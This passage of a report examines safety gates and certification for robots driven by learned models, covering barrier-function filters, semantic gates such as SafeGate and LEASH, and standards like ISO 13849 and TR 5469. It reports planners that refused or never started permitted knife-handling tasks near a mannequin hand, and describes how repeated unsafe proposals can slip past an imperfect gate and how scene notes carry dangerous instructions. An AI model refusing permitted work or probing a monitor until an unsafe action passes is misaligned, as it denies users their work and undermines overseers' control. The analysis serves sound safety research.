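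*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a filter, called AEGIS, between π0.5 and a simulated arm. A vision-language model names the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds it in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and a program encloses it in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. The program uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as h. Calculating the correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

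SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used to test AEGIS, adds an obstacle such as a milk carton or a wine bottle to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions with the obstacle in different places, and each version has 50 runs, 1,600 in total. With AEGIS, the share of runs without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%. The paper's abstract reports these gains as 59.16% and 17.25%, but they are percentage points. Success probably rose because, without AEGIS, obstacles that the arm knocked over often fell on the target or blocked it.

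Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. Yet 22% of the runs had a collision, which they attribute to errors the proof doesn't cover. The vision-language model sometimes chose the wrong object, the detector sometimes found the wrong region, and discarding the farthest fifth of the measured points could make the ellipsoid too small. Other parts of the arm, which the filter doesn't model, also hit things.

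Overruling the model can also leave it in a position its training data never covered, where it may behave erratically. In the suite of long tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 79.6% of runs but completed only 43.8%.

The one-line rule above assumes that an arm can change speed instantly. At 2 metres a second, the rule would require braking at 4 m/s², more than many arms can manage. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) accounts for braking. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, allows methods such as slowing the robot early enough to keep a protective distance from people. The paper defines h as the smallest gap that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus 0.25 metres.

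Their settings include a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s². An arm moving towards a person at 1 metre a second covers 0.15 metres before the brakes respond and another 0.20 metres while braking. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.88 metres in the same 0.55 seconds. The gap at the start must therefore be at least

0.15 + 0.20 + 0.88 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

Conventional filters assume that the person keeps walking at a constant speed, while this one also uses the person's measured acceleration. If the person is slowing down at 2 m/s², they cover only 0.58 metres, so a gap of 1.18 metres is enough.

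In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a conventional controller that could only slow down along its path completed 41 laps. A barrier-function filter that could swerve completed 994 but strayed far from the path. Parma and colleagues' preferred version slows down and also limits how far the arm may stray. Its average path error was 63% lower than the swerving filter's in simulation and about 51% lower on a real arm. If the preferred version can't find a safe movement, it brakes as hard as possible.

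### What a gate can't tell apart

These filters can keep the arm away from a person, but none of them has a variable for what is in the kettle. An engineer could add a limit on the load near the shelf, which would then depend on the wrist sensor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove how much any such gate depends on what it can observe. Let r be the probability that the gate approves an action when it is unsafe, and s the probability that it refuses the same action when it is safe. Then

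r + s + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A full kettle and an empty one look the same to a camera, so δ is 0. A camera-only gate that lets a full kettle onto the weak shelf 5% of the time must refuse an empty one at least 95% of the time. A force sensor that reads "heavy" for 97% of full kettles and 2% of empty ones gives δ = 0.95, so the two error rates can add up to as little as 5%. A more capable model can't beat this limit without better observations. But the robot can sometimes avoid the question by choosing an action that is safe either way, such as putting the kettle on a sturdy counter.

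Wan and colleagues also show what happens when a model keeps trying. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If the model proposes ten unsafe actions in a row and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The proposed remedy is to compute the full set of safe actions first, then switch to the fallback if the model proposes an action outside that set. The gate must also be the model's only route to the motors, and it must not relax its checks because the model reports high confidence.

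### Gates that judge meaning

A robot can put a phone into a bowl of water without breaking any limit on speed or distance. Semantic safety layers are designed to catch such cases by evaluating what the action means.

SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, checks a command before the robot plans anything. A language model first fills in a hazard table. A second stage then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote using a safety standard for personal-care robots. The gate applies fixed rules to decide what to do with the command. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent, and defers to the user if critical information is missing or no template fits.

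Otherwise it authorises the command and writes a contract listing conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. For the kettle, the contract might require that it stays upright, that the load is under 2 kilograms before the arm approaches the shelf, and that the robot stops if a person comes within reach.

On a benchmark of 230 written tasks, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o alone also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. However, when a command was ambiguous and the right response was to ask, SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, which is a serious weakness for instructions with doubtful premises. SafeGate also receives the scene as a written description, so if the description repeats the speaker's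 mistake and lists the kettle as empty, SafeGate has no evidence against it. SafeGate blocked every task in a further 30 simulated scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, use camera images and keep checking while the robot works. Their system is for robots that a general model such as GPT-6 Astra controls directly, and it has three gates:

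- **The task gate** reviews the instruction and is the only gate that can end the task.
- **The action gate** reviews each movement or skill before it starts.
- **The commit gate** pauses a longer skill just before an irreversible step. It currently covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

Each gate gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from a fast "decision model" and blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold. The gates and the planner share a written policy of 13 rules. Under one rule, text in the scene counts as evidence and not as an instruction. Under another, the planner must not claim certainty when safety evidence is missing or conflicting, and the user's approval can't override a hard safety limit.

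They tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks are harmful in themselves, and others need a safer route, such as carrying a drink around a laptop rather than over it. In the rest, a hand or a pet appears partway through, a note in the scene contains a dangerous instruction, or the robot has to remember an earlier fact such as an allergy. The table shows the percentage of runs with harm, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

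| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, without LEASH | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9 | 38.5 |

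Harm fell for every planner, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose. Each zero harm rate on the real arm comes from only 13 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 20%.

How much of the improvement came from the gates is unclear, because the planners without LEASH didn't receive the written policy either. A test with the policy but no gates would separate the two, but Zhu and colleagues considered a full set of such comparisons too expensive. Their logs suggest that the policy accounted for much of the improvement. With the default decision model, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation, and its overall accuracy was about 81%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the remaining harmful requests themselves. More than 99.9% of the later actions that the gates approved for these two planners were safe, but a gate that approved everything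 could score well with a planner that rarely proposes anything unsafe. A robot most needs the gates when its planner is weak, but they let more harm through in that case. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, at least 25 unsafe actions got past the action gate.

The real arm also avoided some harm by not starting tasks. Two of its tasks were to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and to hand over a small knife. Grok 4.7 caused harm in both without LEASH. The other four planners completed neither, with or without LEASH, and in most attempts they never started. In simulation, the two GPT models usually completed such tasks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. They call this the "Human-Presence Gap" and suspect that built-in safety rules cause it.

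RoboRisk provides little evidence on whether asking would help, because whenever a planner asked for clarification or permission, it received the same reply, which granted permission but added no facts.

### What the checker shares with the model

A semantic gate is usually a learned model too, and even separately trained models tend to make some of the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors for this reason. LEASH's gates and planner run on different models, but both use the same camera images and the same 13 rules. A smeared lens or a missing rule could therefore cause errors in both.

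The gates also have less information than the planner. They don't receive its depth measurements, and the action and commit gates receive only the last five actions. If a user mentioned a nut allergy in an earlier request, only the planner and the task gate would have that fact. In the kettle example, all three gates have the same limit as a camera-only gate unless the robot's state includes a load reading.

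One way to reduce this dependence is to use a language model only at the design stage. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related controls, and helps to turn it into a formula that engineers can check:

distance to person ≥ maximum closing speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

Two small computers then run this check independently. Each detects people in camera images, calculates their distance, and slows or stops the robot. Over 10,000 cycles in three test scenes, the delay from camera to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. The system detected a frozen neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Detecting a sensor fault took two seconds, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A failed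 computer could take 40 seconds to restart, while the other kept working.

The formula is easy to inspect, but it omits the distance a person walks while the arm brakes. In the earlier example, the arm moves at 1 metre a second and the person at 1.6, so the closing speed is 2.6 metres a second. With a braking distance of 0.20 metres and a delay of 58 milliseconds, the formula requires a gap of 0.45 metres. But the arm needs 0.4 seconds to brake, and the person walks another 0.64 metres in that time, so they would reach the arm while it was still moving. To prevent that, the gap would have to be about 0.99 metres. Both computers would apply the same formula, so both would classify the smaller gap as safe.

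The second computer protects against hardware faults, but it does not help if the formula is wrong or if the detector on both computers fails to recognise a person. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern in digital controls for nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy.

Huang and colleagues don't claim full certification. They also tried extending the system to semantic checks, with weak results. The system averaged 0.68 for spotting unusual objects and 0.75 for spotting unusual human behaviour, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These checks ran on a separate workstation, outside the robot's control loop.

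### When cutting the power makes things worse

An industrial arm can stop by cutting the power, which needs no working software, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The humanoid's safe state is standing still and balanced, so its balancing software has to keep working during and after the stop.

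Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain detected anyone entering the open side, and a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop. Engineers can use standard methods to estimate how often this part of the system would fail dangerously. In an ordinary machine, two heavy-duty switches would then cut the power, and engineers can estimate their failure rate too. The humanoid relies on its balancing software instead, and nobody has a comparable estimate for that software.

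The humanoid also stops slowly. It took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, depending partly on where it was in its stride. A robot standing on one foot has to finish its step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, including detection and communication, based on the measured wireless delay. With the longest delay the system allows before it declares the connection lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the workspace's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards them.

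The researchers also cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five.

A Simplex design relies on the backup being simpler and better verified than the controller it replaces. On this humanoid, the backup is part of the same proprietary software that makes it walk, and a stop that a model learned in training would have the same problem. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed so that the robot can still recover, and using physical protection against falls. They also point to monitors that predict when a robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely and intervene before then. These monitors learn from data, so they can estimate the probability of a safe stop but can't guarantee one.

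## Can learned arbitration meet the standards applied to conventional fusion?

Safety standards for machines don't demand a guarantee either. They limit how often a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes too close, may fail dangerously. ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of machinery by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Both scales count dangerous failures per hour:

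| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Less than one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1, the standard for makers of industrial robots. The 2011 edition set PL d and SIL 2 as the general requirement for every robot. The 2025 edition keeps that level for Class II robots but requires only PL b or SIL 1 for Class I, where the arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 25 centimetres a second. The Franka arm that LIBERO simulates weighs about 18 kilograms,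 so a real one would be in Class II.

ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and service robots that interact with the public, so it does not cover a kettle robot in a private kitchen. PL d is still a useful benchmark because factories expect it of an ordinary robot arm.

A VLA's arbitration has to meet one of these levels only if the designer relies on it for safety. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. The model's decision about the word "empty" is a safety function if nothing else would keep the full kettle off the weak shelf. If a separate load limit does that, the decision affects only how useful the robot is.

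### How a conventional system earns its level

Under ISO 13849, engineers normally calculate a system's performance level from its parts. They need to know the architecture (one channel or two, with or without self-tests), the average time before each channel fails dangerously, the diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect), and the resistance to common-cause failure.

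Suppose two force sensors each fail dangerously once in a million hours. Self-tests detect 99% of those failures, 10% of failures hit both sensors together, and the robot is in use for 20 years, or 175,200 hours. A simplified form of the calculation in IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, gives

shared failures: 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

separate failures: 0.9² × 0.01 × (10⁻⁶)² × 175,200 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

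The total is just over 10⁻⁷, so the pair reaches PL d and narrowly misses PL e. Shared failures make up nearly all of that total.

These figures depend partly on the calculation method and on convention. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop whose button and monitoring fail dangerously 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour by the ISO 13849 method and 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ times by the IEC 62061 method, a nearly eightfold difference for the same hardware. Both results are far inside the limit for PL e, so the difference doesn't matter there. For common-cause failure, ISO 13849 uses a checklist that awards points for measures such as separating the wiring and using different technologies, and a design passes with 65 points. The 10% in the worked example is a cautious convention. A defender of learned systems can fairly point out that conventional certification involves a good deal of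 engineering judgement.

The calculated rate covers random hardware failures, such as a switch whose contacts weld shut. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are systematic, meaning the same cause produces the same failure every time until someone changes the design. IEC 61508 deals with these faults mainly by regulating how engineers develop the software. They write a specification, review the code and trace every requirement to a test, and the demands become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

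Learned arbitration has the most difficulty with tracing requirements to tests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, explains that when developers train a model, their choice of training data takes the place of the specification. (The full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).) Nothing in that data states what the robot should do when it is told "empty" but measures 2.5 kilograms, so a reviewer has no requirement to trace to a test.

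### Three million hours

Without failure data for the parts, a developer could try to measure the rate directly. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁶, the developer needs a failure-free test long enough that a rate of 10⁻⁶ would have passed it only 5% of the time:

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

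Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years to finish the test, and a hundred robots would need 3.4 years. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the total running time required to 4.7 million hours. For a Class I arm, whose limit is 10⁻⁵, a hundred robots could finish in about four months.

The hours count only if the conditions resemble real use. Three million hours in a tidy laboratory where nobody gives a false instruction would provide no evidence about arbitration. The result also applies to only one version of the model, so developers who retrain it every few months have to start again or justify carrying the old evidence over. Makers of emergency stops avoid this because they can cycle many switches until they fail and calculate the whole system's failure rate from the results. Engineers can't do the same for a VLA, because its layers don't have separate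 failure rates to add up.

### A rough estimate for π0.5

A rough calculation shows how far a current model might be from PL d. Two of the inputs are made up, since nobody has measured them: a robot meets one conflict between an instruction and the scene in every 100 hours, and carrying on causes harm in 1% of cases. The third input is the share of conflicts in which the robot carries on. This is set at 77.2%, the share of simulated runs in which Hou and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the original task.

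harm per hour = 0.01 × 0.772 × 0.01 = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵

That is one harmful event in about 13,000 hours, or 77 times the limit for PL d. It is also nearly eight times the limit for a Class I robot. The result moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Harm per hour | Multiple of the PL d limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 77 |
| One conflict in 10 hours | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 770 |
| One conflict in 1,000 hours | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 |
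| Harm in 0.1% of cases | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 |
| One conflict in 1,000 hours and harm in 0.1% of cases | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.77 |
| The robot carries on in only 1% of conflicts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |

If both invented figures are ten times too high, π0.5 already meets the limit, so the estimate can't show that the model is too dangerous to use. It does show what a developer would have to measure. With the original inputs, the model would need to continue in fewer than 1% of conflicts, instead of 77%, to meet the limit.

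Even with good figures for conflicts and harm, the 77.2% would not be a certified failure rate. It is a rate per conflict in simulation, and it counts completed tasks rather than dangerous events. It therefore includes harmless cases, such as a robot bringing the black bowl, and misses harmful ones, such as a robot dropping the bowl on someone's foot before finishing the task.

The sample is also unrepresentative. The figure comes from 7,065 runs, enough to estimate an ordinary percentage to within about one point. But the runs are all variations on 40 simulated tasks, with deliberately contradictory instructions. More runs of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but would not make the sample more representative of household conditions.

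Ignoring the word "white" is also a systematic fault in the standards' sense, so it doesn't belong in the calculation for random hardware failures. But TR 5469 allows statistics to be used in justifying a learned system. An assessor can put a confidence interval on the error rate if the test data are similar enough to what the robot will encounter in use. It also suggests including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. For a kitchen robot, this would mean many more tests with knives and hot pans than with white bowls.

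### What an assessor can check

| | Conventional fusion and voting | Learned arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Designers know how each sensor errs and how often several fail together | New scenes and instructions resemble the training and test data |
| Evidence | Failure data for the parts, reviewed code, tests with deliberate faults | Success and refusal rates on sample tasks |
| Diagnosis | A self-test or comparison can detect listed faults, and often identify the sensor | The arm moves wrongly, and the cause could be the image, the wording or the training |
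| Change control | Engineers can review a changed rule and retest what depends on it | Retraining can change any behaviour, so developers have to repeat the whole test |

Conventional systems fail too, as the 737 MAX did. But investigators could identify the failed assumption and the missing comparison, and Boeing could add that comparison.

Accidents would be much harder to diagnose with a learned system. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person. The truck keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Better logging would help identify a sensor fault, but it would help less with the training data, because even a complete recording of what the model received and did doesn't explain why it braked for one person and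 not another.

Diagnostic coverage is hard even to define for a VLA. It is the fraction of failures that a monitor catches, so measuring it requires a list of the ways a part can fail. A force sensor can drift, stick or lose its connection. For a model that chooses between the word "empty" and a force reading, the list would have to include every kind of scene and wording in which the model chooses badly. If a monitor catches 99% of the failures in a benchmark, its coverage of failures outside that benchmark is still unknown.

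Change control matters because developers update models often. Suppose a developer finds that a robot hands over hot cups handle-first only when the cup is red, and adds 200 demonstrations to correct this. In a conventional program, an engineer could change the rule for cups and confirm from the code that the load limit hasn't changed. But training on the new demonstrations adjusts weights the model also uses for kettles. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against other risks, and that developers can't test each measure separately.

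The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires ways of verifying safety settings, such as checksums, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. It could confirm that a robot is running the approved weights and catch an accidental update, but it couldn't show whether those weights behave well.

### Three answers, tested on a bowl of peanuts

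Limits on distance, speed and load can't prevent harms that depend on what an object is. Suppose someone with a nut allergy asks for "the nut-free snack mix", and the camera shows a bowl with peanuts in it. Engineers could respond in three ways.

**Learned arbitration can't be a safety function.** The best support for this view is the classification in TR 5469, which sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly in Class II or III, and some safety standards forbid AI outright.

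On this view, the designer can't count on the model to notice the peanuts. IEC 61508 recommends removing a hazard by design first, then adding protective devices, then warning the user. The designer could keep nuts out of the robot's reach, or sell the robot with an instruction not to use it for food. Either would be an honest approach, but would take away some of the reason for having a general-purpose robot. A human carer makes the same decision with no performance level, and a robot that made fewer mistakes than the carer would still fail this test, but nobody has the figures to show that the robot does make fewer.

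**It can be one, if the developer builds a sufficient safety case.** AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is the best-known way to build one for a learned component. It has six stages, and for the peanuts they might look like this:

1. **Scoping.** The developer describes the kitchen, the users and the safety requirement that falls to the model, which is not to hand visible nuts to a person with a recorded allergy.
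2. **Requirements.** The developer turns this into something measurable, such as missing fewer than one conflict in 1,000, in stated lighting and with whole or chopped nuts.
3. **Data.** The developer collects training and test examples and explains why they cover the requirement.
4. **Learning.** The developer trains the model and records the reasons for each important choice.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the training check the model on examples that played no part in it.
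6. **Deployment.** The developer tests the model inside the whole robot and monitors whether the assumptions still hold, for instance whether the camera is clean.

At each stage the developer records a claim, the argument for it and the evidence, and these become part of the robot's safety case. RAISE does something similar for spoken instructions to a car.

Testing is manageable because the requirement concerns one kind of conflict. If an allergic person makes such a request once in 1,000 hours and every miss causes harm, the model must miss fewer than 0.1% of conflicts to keep the rate of harm below 10⁻⁶ per hour. About 3,000 test cases without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, and a robot could attempt that many handovers in a few weeks. However, the cases would have to be as varied as real kitchens, and the assumed rate of requests would need checking after the robot went into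 use.

Current models don't meet that target. Even after refusal training, π0 finished 0.4% of HazardArena's dangerous tasks on a real arm, four times the target rate. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen compared 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, mostly with the help of a language model, and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. The criteria include cost and ease of integration as well as safety, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is unsafe, but the low scores suggest that few developers have assembled the evidence an AMLAS argument needs.

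AMLAS also doesn't set an acceptable error rate or provide a way to convert an argument into a performance level (PL). A manufacturer who has to demonstrate PL d would still need an assessor willing to accept the argument as equivalent. A model that relies on the camera can't detect peanuts that have been ground into the mix, regardless of the argument for its safety.

Learned arbitration need not meet these standards itself if a conventional function covers each hazard. The load limit near the shelf already covers the full kettle. For the peanuts, an engineer could put electronic tags on food containers and a reader in the gripper. A short program would compare the tag with a list of allergies and keep the gripper open if it found a match. This replaces a question about meaning with a comparison of two numbers, which engineers know how to certify.

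The check depends on accurate labelling. If somebody pours peanuts into an untagged bowl, the robot relies on the model again. In the rough estimate for π0.5, conventional functions would have to prevent 98.7% of the harmful cases to bring the total down to the PL d limit. If they prevented 95%, the remainder would still be almost four times the limit.

TR 5469 describes this approach as an option when developers can't test a model adequately, but it treats existing safety standards as sufficient for any class of AI only if the model has no effect on the safety function. A model that changes how often the function has to act still has an indirect effect, and for Class III models the report offers no adequate methods in that case either. For example, a VLA that keeps driving the arm towards people makes the light curtain and brakes work more often, so the designer would need to show that both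 can cope with the worst behaviour the model could produce. The report also warns that if the limits are too tight, the limiter ends up determining the robot's behaviour and the model serves little purpose.

The conventional approach is the strongest of the three wherever a sensor can measure the hazard or somebody has labelled it. That leaves many rare hazards that no sensor measures and nobody thought to label. For those, only a safety case could give a model credit for noticing the peanuts, and the evidence so far supports a safety case for, at most, a narrow task in a well-described place. Until developers have better evidence, a manufacturer should treat the model's caution as an extra benefit and leave it out of the calculation.

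### Rules still being written

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published on 8 January 2024, is a technical report, so it gives advice but no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a robot against. Its intended successor is a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Work on Part 1, which will contain the requirements, officially began on 6 May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

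According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the specification will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around an AI system, so it allows for both a safety case and conventional protection. Manufacturers are to use it with the existing standards, so it won't replace the performance levels.

The European Union is also replacing its 2006 Machinery Directive with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess before sale. One category is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving".

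It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a VLA whose weights are frozen after training. The term could mean only systems that keep learning in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, interprets it as also covering behaviour learned during training. That interpretation makes sense as safety policy, since a frozen model can be just as hard to assess as one that keeps learning, but a blog's interpretation has no legal force.

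The European Union's AI Act would have placed its own requirements on machines with high-risk AI. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, and most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

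That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies, possibly without its AI-specific requirements. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements apply throughout. Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

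The Omnibus adopted a fairly broad definition of a safety component, covering any component whose purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety or whose failure would endanger people or property. A VLA that could drop a kettle on someone seems to meet the second condition, even if its maker never meant it to protect anybody. But under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product must also be assessed by an outside body. A manufacturer who says that the VLA isn't "self-evolving", or that conventional functions provide all the safety, might therefore avoid both the outside assessment and the AI requirements due in 2028.
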